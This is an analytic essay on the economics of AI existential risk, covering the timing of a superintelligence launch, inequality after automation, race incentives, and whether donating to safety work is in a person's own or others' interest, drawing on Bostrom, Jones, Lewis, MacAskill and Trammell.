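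No launch date suits all of them. A surgeon can operate now on the patient who wants that and let the other wait, but launching superintelligence would affect everyone at once. To compensate the 20-year-old for launching now rather than in ten years, her life after a successful launch would have to be about 19% better than it would otherwise be. More galaxies could achieve that if she valued each additional one as much as the last, but if limited resources would satisfy most of her wants, only a safer launch would help.

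Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off strengthens the case for speed. People in poor countries are younger on average than people in rich countries, but still have fewer years left on average. He rejects the view that 70 years is a full life and that the young therefore have more to lose. In one study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. He thinks love for other people changes little on balance, since grandparents want their grandchildren to be safe and grandchildren want their grandparents to live.

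The 97% limit depends heavily on its assumptions. If medicine added only 20 years to the average person's 40, the limit would be 33%. If she cared 3% less about each successive year, it would be 44%, even with 1,400 years to gain. It would be about 49% for someone with satiable preferences who is half satisfied by 40 years.

The calculation also ignores who gets the years. One critic pointed out that it would favour a deal that is certain to kill 97% of people and lets the other 3% live for 1,400 years. With 8 billion people, 7.76 billion would die at once. The remaining 240 million would live 336 billion years in total, slightly more than the 320 billion that all 8 billion people would otherwise have lived. The reply was that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, and doesn't mean that a 97% risk is acceptable. Another critic, in an online discussion of the paper titled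 *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, expected people to quote the calculation as a vague argument for moving fast anyway.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper that way and finds the position abhorrent, although at 58 he has more to gain from an early launch than a 20-year-old does. Bostrom actually recommends building a system quickly and then, in many cases, pausing for months or a few years before releasing it, because he expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists and researchers can test it. He also warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret military programmes or become a permanent ban.

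How long people should wait to deploy AGI depends heavily on whether they count future generations. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that selfish people who want to survive should accept more. This is because an individual who waits may die of any cause, while humanity loses everything only if something else causes extinction first. He therefore warns that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk, since they could lower the danger enough for selfish developers to go ahead.

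### Lost wages and slower catch-up

Even if nobody dies, many people will lose something they were counting on. If machines can do every job, someone who owns nothing but her ability to work loses her only source of income. A graduate who owes $50,000 and never earns a salary starts with a negative share of wealth. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, because they borrowed against future wages.

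American workers' share of business output has fallen since 2000, for reasons that may have little to do with AI, but a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean lower pay. Output needed to grow by only 21% over that period to keep workers' total pay from falling, and it has grown by far more. So far, workers have mostly become worse off only relative to owners. Falling employment in occupations whose work AI can do, while the same firms kept hiring in other, similar occupations, would be better evidence that AI is taking jobs than the falling share is.

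Poor countries could lose their main way of becoming rich. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich countries, because their many workers became much more productive once these countries imported modern equipment and methods. Trammell and Patel cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who argued in 2021 that this faster growth would end when machines could replace labour. Countries' incomes per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with.

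A country with a tenth of a rich country's income per person will take about 115 years to catch up if it grows two percentage points faster. If that advantage disappears after ten years, the rich country will stay about eight times richer for as long as the two grow at the same rate. People in both countries may still become very wealthy.

Owning natural resources would help only a few of these countries. The Gulf states attract data centres because they have oil, but even if the poorest countries owned all the world's natural resources, their share of world income would probably stay below 5% for a long time. Foreigners also own much of the natural resources in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's. Redistribution between countries would therefore become more valuable, but Trammell and Patel consider it even less likely than a global tax on capital.

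After full automation, young people could no longer catch up by saving from their wages. A 60-year-old would still have the savings from a career, while a 20-year-old would have only what her parents chose to give her. She would also have lost more years of life if the transition had gone wrong. Equal shares would remove most of the difference in wealth, but shares based on existing wealth would make it permanent.

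Some rich people would lose as well. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish between wealth becoming more concentrated and wealth changing hands, for example when a fortune in one industry becomes worthless and an obscure start-up takes over the market. Diversifying protects against some of these losses, but a country that depends on a single industry can't easily do it, and investors may not have time to move their money. The losses wouldn't make the result fairer to poor people as a group, because a few of them would simply have swapped places with the rich.

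### Rushing to get rich before the division

A critic of AI 2040's epilogue on inequality expects people who want to get rich before the division between rich and poor becomes permanent to make reckless bets, cut corners and oppose any safety measure that might delay their profits.

Suppose an investor's company has a 40% chance of winning the race if it launches now. A required year of safety tests would let rivals catch up, reducing that chance to 25%, but would also reduce the chance that everyone dies from 20% to 15%. The investor gets ten equal shares if his company wins and nothing if it loses. If his preferences are linear, launching now is worth 3.2 shares to him and waiting is worth 2.1, so he opposes the tests. If everyone got one share no matter who won, launching now would be worth 0.80 shares to him and waiting 0.85, so he would support them.

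Expecting a permanent division doesn't make everybody want to hurry, though. A worker with $20,000 who saves $10,000 a year would have $70,000 after a five-year delay, so she would enter the division with a much larger share. A delay hurts people who are ahead now and might not be later. Unfortunately, these include the owners and employees of the leading AI companies, whose leads Bostrom measures in months.

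Bostrom and colleagues write that developers in such a race would put less into safety research, be less willing to wait while someone installed and tested safeguards, and avoid safeguards that slowed their systems. Developers wouldn't give up on safety entirely, because control of a ruined world would be worthless to the winner. *Superintelligence 28* also quotes the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who doubts that a simple race model fits the industry well. Customers may reward careful companies, and some safety work may make a product better.

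There is little evidence that people already behave this way. Jokes about escaping the "permanent underclass" have spread online, so the idea is familiar, but that doesn't show that anyone has resisted a safety rule because of it. Trammell and Patel advise people who want a large share to invest early and take unusual risks, so at least some economists draw the same conclusion about what would pay. But companies raced each other for profit long before anyone talked about owning galaxies, and it is hard to distinguish that motive from a fear of being left behind forever. One test would be whether AI company employees who expect wealth to become permanent oppose delays more than colleagues who hold as much stock but expect governments to redistribute wealth.

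Promising everyone a share would reduce this pressure for most people. An investor with satiable preferences who was sure of even a small part of a galaxy would gain almost nothing more by winning, so he would prefer the year of tests. The investor with linear preferences is much harder to persuade. In the example above, he would support the tests only if about 96% of all resources went into equal shares, or over 99.9% if winning brought him a thousand shares instead of ten. If less were promised, only a rule he couldn't escape would make him wait.

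## Whether to donate to existential risk work for your own sake

People who are worried about AI can donate to existential risk work, such as testing AI systems or looking for better ways to align them, without waiting for a rule that slows AI developers down. A donor will then have less money when transformative AI arrives, and possibly a smaller share of space.

The prudential argument for donating to existential risk work is based on what is good for the donor, rather than on ethics. A good future could give her an extremely long and rich life, so even a small increase in the chance of such a future might be worth more to her than whatever she would otherwise have bought with the money.

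### How much of a life could lie in the far future

In *Prudential Longtermism*, the philosophers Gustafsson and Kosonen defend the view that some people alive today have most of their well-being at stake in the far future (more than 100 years from now). This is possible even though nearly everyone alive now expects to be dead by then, because a small chance of living much longer can outweigh a large chance of living a normal life.

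Their simplest case is a treatment that stops ageing. A 30-year-old American can expect to live about 50 more years. If she stopped ageing but still had the 0.13% yearly risk of death that Americans of her age have, she could expect about 770 more years, of which 94 would fall in the next century. Let $a$ be the chance that such a treatment works for her. Most of her expected years lie in the far future if

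$$(770-94)\,a > 94\,a + 50\,(1-a)$$

which is true if $a$ is above about 8%.

Gustafsson and Kosonen also define a strong version, under which she can expect at least 10,000 times as many years in the far future as in the next century. Stopping ageing isn't enough, because even if the treatment were certain to work, her yearly risk of death would have to fall to about one in a million. Freezing her brain after death so that doctors might revive it later has the same problem, because an accident could still destroy the revived brain.

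It might be enough to upload her, which means scanning her brain and running a simulation of it on a computer for as long as somebody supplied the power. This would do her no good if the simulation weren't conscious, or if it were a different person with her memories. Many philosophers think that what matters in survival is a chain of memories and other mental links from one year to the next, which a simulation could continue. Others think a person has to keep the same brain to survive, and on their view uploading is no better than dying.

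Even if the chain is what matters, it may weaken over time. Suppose she keeps a fraction $w$ of her psychology each year and cares about her later self in proportion to how much is left. An endless life is then worth only $w/(1-w)$ years to her now. If she keeps 99% each year, that is 99 years, and if she keeps 99.9%, it is 999. For the strong version to hold, she would have to keep 99.9999%. This has the same effect as discounting the future, but it comes from forgetting rather than impatience. Someone who thinks an unbroken chain is enough, however much she forgets, has no reason to discount.

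Copies could make up for the forgetting, because a computer that can run one simulation can run a million. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that having more copies is better for the original person. Suppose one copy of her would live for four years. Adding a second copy that lives for one year doesn't seem to make things worse for her. Giving each copy three years instead seems better, since the total rises from five years to six. So two copies that live for three years each are better for her than one that lives for four.

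The second step is easier to doubt than they allow. The first copy loses a year and never experiences the two years the other gains. If the original person instead treats having two copies as an even chance of becoming either one, she should prefer the single copy with four years.

Gustafsson and Kosonen also consider a statistical reason not to expect a very long life. If someone were going to live for a million years, nearly every moment of her life would come after her hundredth birthday. Finding herself at 30 would be surprising, so her youth is some evidence that her life will be short. One reply is that she should compare herself with everyone who ever lives, not only with her own later selves, but they doubt that this fully answers the argument.

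Someone who believes all this would not necessarily donate to AI safety. Gustafsson and Kosonen say these beliefs also favour funding research on life extension and accepting more risk from AI, since faster progress makes the treatments more likely to arrive in time. Unlike a delay, a safety donation can reduce the danger without making anyone wait, but it still does little for a dying 80-year-old. If her life expectancy is one year and her risk of death stays constant, she has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of living another ten years.

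### The donor's calculation

Suppose a donor has wealth $W$ and gives away $d$, which raises the chance that humanity survives by $\Delta$. Let $V$ be how good each year of life after a successful transition would be for her and $L$ the number of such years she can expect. Let $q$ be the chance that she survives and wealth still buys a share of the future. If her preferences are logarithmic, donating is in her interest when

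$$\Delta V L > q\,L\,\ln\frac{W}{W-d} + C$$

The left side is her gain from a better chance of survival. The right side contains both her expected loss from a smaller share and $C$, her loss from having less to spend today. One unit is the benefit of being about 2.7 times as rich for a year.

Suppose that surviving is worth 40 units a year. The economist Charles Jones provides a rough check on this number in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He uses the value that American policymakers put on a life to calculate that a year of life is worth about six times what an average American consumes in a year. With logarithmic preferences, living at today's American standard is then 6 units better than being dead. An equal share of the Sun's output would add about 31 units, for a total of 37.

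We also assume that $1 billion spent on safety cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and we ignore present consumption for now.

Someone with $10 billion who gives away $1 billion gains 0.001 × 40, or 0.04 units. She also becomes 10% poorer, so she loses 0.105 units if wealth still buys a share. Donating is therefore in her interest if $q$ is below about 38%. The earlier estimates of $q$ ranged from 0.04% to 18%, so on these assumptions donating is in her interest under all of them.

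Someone with $100,000 who gives away $1,000 cuts the risk by one in a billion. She gains 0.00000004 units and stands to lose 0.01, so donating is in her interest only if $q$ is below about 4 in a million. Even the most pessimistic of the earlier estimates of $q$ is a hundred times that threshold.

A donated dollar reduces existential risk by the same amount whoever gives it, but losing it matters 100,000 times as much to the saver as to the billionaire. A small donation is in a person's own interest if their wealth is above $q$ times $25 billion.

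A longer life doesn't change this result, because $L$ appears on both sides. Living for a million years instead of a thousand makes survival more valuable to the donor, but also gives her more time to enjoy a larger share.

The length of her life does matter if she would otherwise spend the money today. Suppose the saver lives on $50,000 a year and pays for her gift by spending $1,000 less this year. She loses about 0.02 units once and gains 0.00000004 units for each year she expects to live after the transition, so she would need to expect about 500,000 years to break even. If she expects the 1,400 years in Bostrom's calculation, she gains less than a three-hundredth of what she loses. If she keeps only 99.9% of her psychology each year and cares about her future self in proportion to what remains, no life is long enough. The strong version of prudential longtermism could therefore give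 someone a reason to spend less now, but it doesn't help her choose between giving her savings away and holding them for a share of the future.

### Changing the assumptions

The table shows how wealthy someone has to be before donating is in her own interest, for each of the three estimates of $q$. It still leaves out present consumption.

| Assumptions | If $q$ is 18% | If $q$ is 3% | If $q$ is 0.04% |
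|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $4.5 billion | $750 million | $10 million |
| Surviving is worth 6 units (today's American standard of living) | $30 billion | $5 billion | $67 million |
| Surviving is worth 83 units (an equal share of everything within reach, at most) | $2.2 billion | $360 million | $4.8 million |
| $1 billion cuts the risk by only 0.01 points | $45 billion | $7.5 billion | $100 million |

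Someone above the line should keep donating until she reaches it, as long as her last dollar does as much good as her first. With $10 billion and a $q$ of 3%, she would give away all but $750 million. In practice, the best projects would be fully funded well before that, so she would probably stop sooner.

Satiable preferences change the answer much more than any of these numbers. Jones uses a curve that fits them. If $c$ is how many times richer someone is than an average American today, each year of her life is worth

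$$u(c) = 7 - \frac{1}{c}$$

Life today is worth 6 units, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. When the saver gives away $1,000, her better chance of survival is now worth at most 0.000000007 units. But if the future makes her $c$ times richer, being 1% poorer lowers the value of her life by only about $0.01/c$ units. If she expects to become more than about 1.4 million times richer, she should donate even if she is certain that wealth will buy a share. An equal share of the Sun's output would make her trillions of times richer.

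This applies only to money she keeps in the hope of owning part of space. Most people with $100,000 are keeping it for retirement or in case they lose their job, and after full automation it might be their only income. In such futures $c$ is close to 1, and losing 1% of her savings would hurt her far more than the gift would help her. So a saver with satiable preferences has good selfish reasons to keep what she might need to live on, but almost none to keep more.

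For someone with linear preferences who cares only about her own share, surviving is worth no more than that share. If only wealth can buy space, $q$ does not affect her decision, and she should donate only if the gift raises her chance of survival by a larger proportion than it reduces her wealth. Starting from the 81% chance in the survey of AI researchers, the $1 billion gift raises that chance by about an eighth of 1% in relative terms and makes the billionaire 10% poorer. She would need more than $810 billion for even a small donation to be worthwhile.

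### How much risk a selfish society should accept

The shape of people's preferences also determines how much danger they should accept to get richer. In Jones's simplest model, people can run an advanced AI for as many years as they like. Each year it makes them 10% richer and has a 1% chance of killing everyone. A year of life is now worth 6 years of consumption, and they should stop once it is worth 10, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

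With logarithmic preferences, that value rises very slowly, so people should keep running the AI for 40 years. They end up 55 times richer if they survive, but have a one in three chance of dying out. With the curve that never rises above 7, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of dying out. If the yearly risk is 2%, people should never switch the AI on under either kind of preferences.

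Jones assumes that nobody gets richer without the AI. A summary and extension of his model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year, which makes the gamble less attractive.

Accepting risk from AI is more attractive if AI also improves medicine. In a second version of Jones's model, people with capped preferences should accept a one-time existential risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% growth, and infinite wealth would raise this only to 7.1%. If the AI also doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, they should accept up to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose their value in this model the way extra consumption does.

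### How much it should spend to reduce the risk

These calculations take the danger as fixed, but people can also pay to reduce it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much a society should spend if its members care only about themselves. They divide their income between consumption and safety for about ten years, and then everyone either dies or lives on. If $s$ is the fraction of income they spend on safety, the best choice satisfies

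$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times v$$

Here $\eta$ is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, $\delta$ is the risk that remains, and $v$ is the value of the rest of someone's life divided by a year's consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which makes $v$ about 180. With a risk of 1% and a cautious $\eta$ of 0.01, the right side is 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 2% of their income on safety.

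Jones's full calculation gives a much higher figure. He assumes that the risk of extinction is 1%, that half of this risk would remain however much was spent, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Under these assumptions, the society should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. If people also cared about one future generation as large as their own, they should spend 29.5%.

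The inputs are very uncertain, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. On average, the selfish society should spend 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the simulations it should spend nothing, because the risk is tiny or money hardly reduces it. He compares these amounts with the roughly 4% of GDP that Americans gave up during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said the right amount is at least 1% of American GDP, which is over $310 billion a year and far above present spending.

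Jones expects money to achieve much less than the donor's calculation above assumes. At his baseline rate, the first $1 billion would cut the risk by only about 0.00001 percentage points, roughly 9,000 times less than the 0.1 points used there. With a $q$ of 3%, a selfish donor would need nearly $7 trillion for giving to be worthwhile. Part of the difference comes from his low estimate of the danger. If the risk is 19%, as in the survey, and money removes the same fraction of it, the donor would need about $350 billion, still more than almost anyone has.

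His rate is for a programme that spends trillions, though. The first few billion might do much more good per dollar, since they would go to the most promising projects. Nobody has measured either rate, and the claim that billionaires should donate out of self-interest depends heavily on the more optimistic one.

### Why selfish savers would still not donate

In Jones's model, society spends a great deal on safety even though each dollar does very little, because each dollar protects everybody. At his baseline, the first dollar is worth about three dollars to Americans as a group. That benefit is shared among 340 million people, so the person who spends the dollar receives less than a hundred-millionth of a dollar in benefit.

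Safety from extinction is a public good. Suppose ten million people with $100,000 each give $1,000. Together they raise $10 billion, which under the original assumptions cuts the risk by one percentage point. Each of them gains 0.4 units and loses at most 0.01, so they should all welcome this bargain, even if they are sure that wealth will buy galaxies.

But the savers face the same free-rider problem as the owners who wanted common projects. A saver's gift accounts for only 0.00000004 of the 0.4 units, and she gets the rest even if she keeps her $1,000.

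Fairly few people would have to cooperate. A binding agreement to give $1,000 each benefits its members if more than about 250,000 × $q$ people join. With a $q$ of 3%, about 7,500 savers would be enough, though at Jones's rate it would take nearly 70 million.

Some people would ignore a one-in-a-billion effect. A summary of Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* explains that discounting very small probabilities is appealing because it protects people from absurd conclusions, such as that they should hand their wallet to any stranger who promises a large enough reward. This seems reasonable for one person deciding alone, but if all ten million savers do it, together they ignore a percentage point of extinction risk, which is not a tiny probability.

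A government can solve the problem by taxing everyone. A selfish saver who would never donate $1,000 still has a reason to vote for a tax that takes $1,000 each from her and ten million others. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that the standard cost-benefit analysis governments already use justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Voters can agree without caring about the distant future or expecting to live for a million years.

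Jones suggests taxing the chips that run AI and using the money for safety research. He sees a similar problem among AI companies. Each may think that the race will continue without it, and that it might as well take part because it is safer than its rivals. A tax on chips would reach every company that buys them, although it would have to be very high to slow any of them down. Campaigning for the tax is itself a public good, so selfish people will do too little of it too, but voting for it costs them much less than $1,000.

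### A smaller moon and a place in history

The calculations so far include only safety and wealth. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander (January 2026) adds two reasons not to hold on to money. He is writing for well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear they have only a few years to get rich before they join a permanent underclass.

Alexander's first reason is that even a future in which a few oligarchs own everything would be comfortable for everyone else. He thinks only a narrow range of futures would turn out this way, and that AI will probably either kill everyone or make everyone rich. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to people who have less. Alexander jokes that if Amodei became one of the oligarchs, the worst case for an ordinary person would be owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

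The arithmetic supports Alexander. By Ord's lowest estimate, the average galaxy within reach has about 50 billion stars. Someone who owned two such galaxies could give a star to each of the 8 billion people alive today and keep more than 90% of the stars.

The pledge is a weaker point. Readers objected that Amodei might break it, or that someone who never made a pledge might end up with everything. Others answered that more than 200 billionaires have promised to give away at least half of their wealth, and that one generous oligarch would be enough. If five oligarchs each had a 30% chance of being generous, and their decisions were independent, there would be an 83% chance that at least one was. But people who had seized power together could well share an attitude to everyone else, and a hostile oligarch might take back what a generous one had given.

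Even a reliable gift would leave people dependent on the giver. Someone who lives on an oligarch's moon may be very comfortable but have no way to object if the oligarch changes the rules. That is a reason to want power to be widely shared, but not much of a reason for one saver to keep an extra $1,000, because a 1% larger moon would leave her just as powerless.

Alexander's second reason is fame. If humanity settles millions of galaxies, a vast number of future historians will study the few billion people who were alive when AI arrived, probably using most of the internet of 2026. He gives the example of Saint Veronica, who is still famous 2,000 years after giving Jesus a cloth to wipe his face, while nobody knows who the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem was. He suggests people would rather have historians honour them for helping humanity survive than own a moon 20% bigger than their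 neighbours'.

A good reputation among future people could change the donor's calculation because, unlike safety, credit for a donation goes only to the donor. With a $q$ of 3%, a saver who gives away $1,000 loses an expected 0.0003 units a year, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of what surviving is worth to her. If she values the reputation more than that loss, she should donate even though her effect on the risk is negligible. Ordinary satisfaction at having helped could be enough too.

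A donor might not get much attention. If ten million people paid for the work equally, each would get 0.00001% of the credit. Alexander's imaginary heroine gets a cathedral for her 0.000038501%, but he isn't entirely serious about that. Some people also don't care what strangers will think of them in ten million years, and the argument gives them no reason to start caring.

Fame is also a poor guide to which work to fund. Veronica doesn't appear in the Gospels and may never have existed, so fame can depend more on a good story than on a good deed. Alexander says that people who get everything wrong will be famous too, and mentions Pontius Pilate. Someone who mainly wants a place in history could get one by building a dangerous AI, or by paying for a conspicuous safety project that achieves nothing. Donors who hope for credit would do better to assume that future historians will know which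 projects worked.

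## Whether to donate to existential risk work for the sake of others

If $1,000 cuts the risk of extinction by one in a billion, it saves, on average, eight of the 8 billion people alive now. A selfish saver ignores nearly all of that benefit because it goes to other people. An impartial donor counts all of it and may also count the people who will be born only if humanity survives.

### The lives that extinction would prevent

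In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost if humanity settles space later than it could. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around the Milky Way, and assumed it has $10^{13}$ stars. If computers around each star performed $10^{42}$ operations a second, and simulating a human mind took $10^{17}$, the supercluster could support $10^{38}$ people at once. If each person lives for a century, every second of delay means about $10^{29}$ fewer lives. Even if people have to be biological and each star supports only 10 billion of them, the loss is over 10 trillion lives a second.

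Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though delay wastes some of what galaxies could support. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay loses less than a billionth of that potential, while one percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth of it in expectation. He estimated that cutting the risk by one point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. On Ord's figures, it would take 67 million years of delay to lose 1% of the galaxies within reach.

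The argument depends on the premise that creating a happy person does about as much good as giving an existing person the same amount of happy life. On a person-affecting view it doesn't, and extinction is bad mainly because it cuts short the lives of people who already exist. Bostrom put that loss at about 40 years for each of the 6 billion people then alive. He thought this made extinction comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, so a donor who holds the person-affecting view should fund work on whichever problem she can do most about.

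His answer changes if some people alive now could live long enough to benefit from space. He thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%. A 1% chance of living a billion years is worth 10 million years on average, if later years are as good as earlier ones. But people can enjoy those years only if the technology arrives before they die, so a donor who counts only existing people has to care about speed as well as safety.

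### What a year of life costs

Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimated how much it costs to save a year of life for people who are already alive. There were 7.6 billion of them, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so extinction would have cost each person 32.5 years and everyone together 247 billion. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, or 0.01% a year, and supposed that spending $1 billion would remove a hundredth of one year's risk. The life-years saved are then

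$$247\text{ billion}\times 0.0001\times 0.01 \approx 247{,}000$$

at about $4,000 each. Lewis used ranges instead of single numbers, which gave him a cost of $1,500 to $26,000 and a mean of $9,200. He concluded that the best global health charities save years of life more cheaply, but that existential risk work still compares well with what rich countries spend on healthcare.

His 1% now looks low. The philosopher William MacAskill cites estimates of extinction risk this century that range from 1% to 16%, and people who worry about AI expect much of the danger to come soon. The table shows how the simple version of the calculation changes, assuming 8 billion people would each lose 32.5 years.

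| Assumptions | Cost of a year of life |
|---|---|
| Lewis's inputs | $4,000 |
| 16% risk, spread over the century | $240 |
| 16% risk, all within ten years | $24 |
| The same, but each dollar does a tenth as much | $240 |
| $1 billion cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points | $4 |
| Jones's baseline | $35,000 |

The fourth row is included because extra money does less in a field that already has plenty. If each doubling of spending removes the same fraction of the risk, a dollar does a tenth as much good once the field is ten times larger. The field may grow that much soon. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) expects AI to produce hundreds of billions of dollars in new charitable money, though not all of it will go to safety.

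The last two rows use the rates from the selfish donor's calculation, which differ by a factor of about 9,000. The rows with higher risks differ from Lewis's by a factor of at most 160. Someone judging whether existential risk work is a good buy for people alive today would therefore learn more from evidence about what safety spending achieves than from a better estimate of the risk.

Longer lives would lower the cost per year of life in every row. If survivors could expect to live the 1,400 years in Bostrom's later calculation, each year would cost about 1/43 as much, or under $100 with Lewis's inputs.

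Lewis also points out that the timing of the danger matters. Someone who counts only people alive now has little reason to prevent an extinction in 2120, because nearly all of those people will be dead by then. Someone who also counts people who will be born whatever we do has more reason. The two would agree about a danger in the next ten years, which would kill mostly people alive today.

### How the division changes what a donor saves

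Lewis's method counts a year of life the same whether the person is rich or destitute. Under the logarithmic preferences from the selfish donor's calculation, a year with an equal share of the Sun's output is worth about 37 units, and a year at today's American standard of living is worth 6. If a few people will own nearly everything and everyone else will live like Americans today, saving humanity does about a sixth as much good for the people saved as it would if everyone had an equal share. On Jones's capped curve, a year with an equal share is worth 7 units, compared with 6 at today's American standard.

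The loss could be much larger if automation removed people's wages and no other income replaced them. Survival might then be worth very little to the poorest, and a donor who wanted to help them could do better by campaigning for a citizen's dividend.

For a donor who counts future people, the value of preventing extinction depends on what the owners of space do with it. Bostrom's figures are for a future in which every star supports as many good lives as it can. If owners use a tenth of the stars in a way she considers valuable and waste the rest, preventing extinction is worth a tenth of what those figures imply. If some owners create enough suffering to outweigh the good, preventing extinction could make things worse by her standards.

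### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, combines the two questions in one formula. Let $S$ be the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, whether through extinction or a takeover by misaligned AI. Let $F$ be how good the future will be on average if it does, as a fraction of the best future that people could realistically achieve. The expected value of the future is then roughly

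$$S\times F$$

In MacAskill's example, which is close to his own view, $S$ is 80% and $F$ is 10%, so the future is worth 8% of the best one on average. Raising $S$ to 100% would bring this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Raising $F$ to 100% would bring it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising $F$ from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

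The ratio between the two gains is

$$\frac{S(1-F)}{F(1-S)}$$

The ratio rises to about 9,800 if $S$ is 99% and $F$ is 1%. Someone who thinks a healthy, free and comfortable life for everyone is already about as good as a future can get might instead put $F$ at 90%. With $S$ back at 80%, the ratio is 0.44, and she has more to gain from survival. Much of the disagreement about priorities is therefore about whether the good that people can do with resources levels off, as it does for satiable wants, or keeps growing in proportion to the resources.

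MacAskill adds that the worlds a donor saves may be worse than average. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be in a well-run world, where $F$ is 19% and the risk is 2%, or a badly run one, where $F$ is 1% and the risk is 38%. The averages are still 10% and 20%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance she is in the badly run world, so the future she saves is worth, on average, only 1.9% of the best future. Donations to safety would then do about a fifth as much good as they seemed to.

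Human extinction would also be less of a loss if other intelligent life took our place. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilisation, and that there is about an even chance of aliens settling this part of space if nobody from Earth does. These possibilities reduce the expected loss from a pandemic that kills only humans, but they matter much less for a misaligned AI, which might take the resources in space for itself.

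Fair allocation would raise $F$ only if it changed how people use space. If 10% of people would use a share well by the donor's standards, then on average 10% of space would be used well, whether everyone gets an equal share or one person chosen at random gets everything. Equal shares do better if the sort of person who seizes everything would use it worse than the average person, or if owners trade and pay for common projects that many of them value a little. A donor who mainly wants a high $F$ should therefore care about the rules for trade and taxes at least as much as about the size of each share.

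### Which of the two anyone can change

The usual reply to MacAskill is that people know how to reduce some extinction risks but have little idea how to improve a future that may last billions of years. He calls this the strongest argument against his view. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research, whereas good rules for space need the agreement of many governments, some of which would be worse off under them. Work on space governance done now may also prove irrelevant, or superintelligent advisers may later do it better and much faster.

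People already want to survive. Based on the value US agencies put on a life, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that kills them all by 0.1 percentage points. MacAskill sees no similar demand for putting distant galaxies to good use. Work on that problem is therefore neglected, so the first donors may find cheap opportunities, but they also have to persuade people to care.

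He guesses that flourishing has about 100 times as much at stake as survival, is 10 to 100 times more neglected, and is 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. The last two roughly cancel out, which would make work on flourishing about 100 times as valuable. But he claims only that the two are roughly comparable, because he is least confident in his guess about how hard progress is.

That guess is hard to check. Suppose $1 billion cut the risk from 20% to 19.8%, which would raise the value of the future by 0.02% of the value of the best one. To match this, the same money spent on allocation would only have to raise $F$ from 10% to 10.025%, and nobody could tell whether a project had made so small a difference.

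MacAskill gives a reason to try: work on AI takeover looked hopeless a decade ago and became practical once researchers had built up the field. People can also practise on smaller versions of the problem, such as who may mine asteroids. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* proposes getting countries to agree that the Outer Space Treaty forbids seizing space resources, and making new institutions expire unless members renew them. The precedent for expiry is Intelsat, the international satellite network, whose founders started with interim agreements and began negotiating permanent ones five years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade other countries to join the United States.

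Projects like these could produce results within a few years. Changing what people will want to do with a galaxy takes much longer, so a donor who expects superintelligence in two years has more reason to choose safety work than one who expects it in twenty.

### The case for keeping the money and giving later

A donor who cares about how people use space could also keep her money, buy part of the future and direct it herself. Trammell had already made a general case for waiting to give when he and Patel wrote about inequality. In a podcast interview with him about "patient philanthropy", Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) give the example of $1,000 invested at 5% a year, which grows to about $125,000 in 100 years and $17 million in 200. Later donors also know more. For example, nobody could have known 200 years ago that bed nets prevent malaria.

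Trammell said that most people care little about the distant future, so claims on distant-future resources are cheap. A 100-year lease on land costs about 90% as much as the land. Someone who buys the land and sells the lease therefore gets the use of the land after the first century for about 10% of its price. If the same discount applied again, the use of the land after two centuries would cost about 1% of its price.

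How fast to spend depends on what other donors do. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models a patient and an impatient donor who fund the same cause. In the simplest outcome, the impatient one pays for everything at first while the patient one invests, and after a certain date only the patient one pays. For someone who decides alone, he uses a standard formula for the fraction of a fund to spend each year,

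$$\alpha = \frac{r\gamma - r + \delta}{\gamma}$$

where $r$ is the return, $\delta$ is the discount rate and $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra spending loses its effect. A donor who doesn't discount the future for its own sake can still use $\delta$ for the yearly chance that her money becomes useless. If $\gamma$ is 1, she should spend exactly that fraction each year, whatever her return. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, her return is 30% and $\delta$ is 10%, the formula gives a negative number, which means that it always pays to wait longer.

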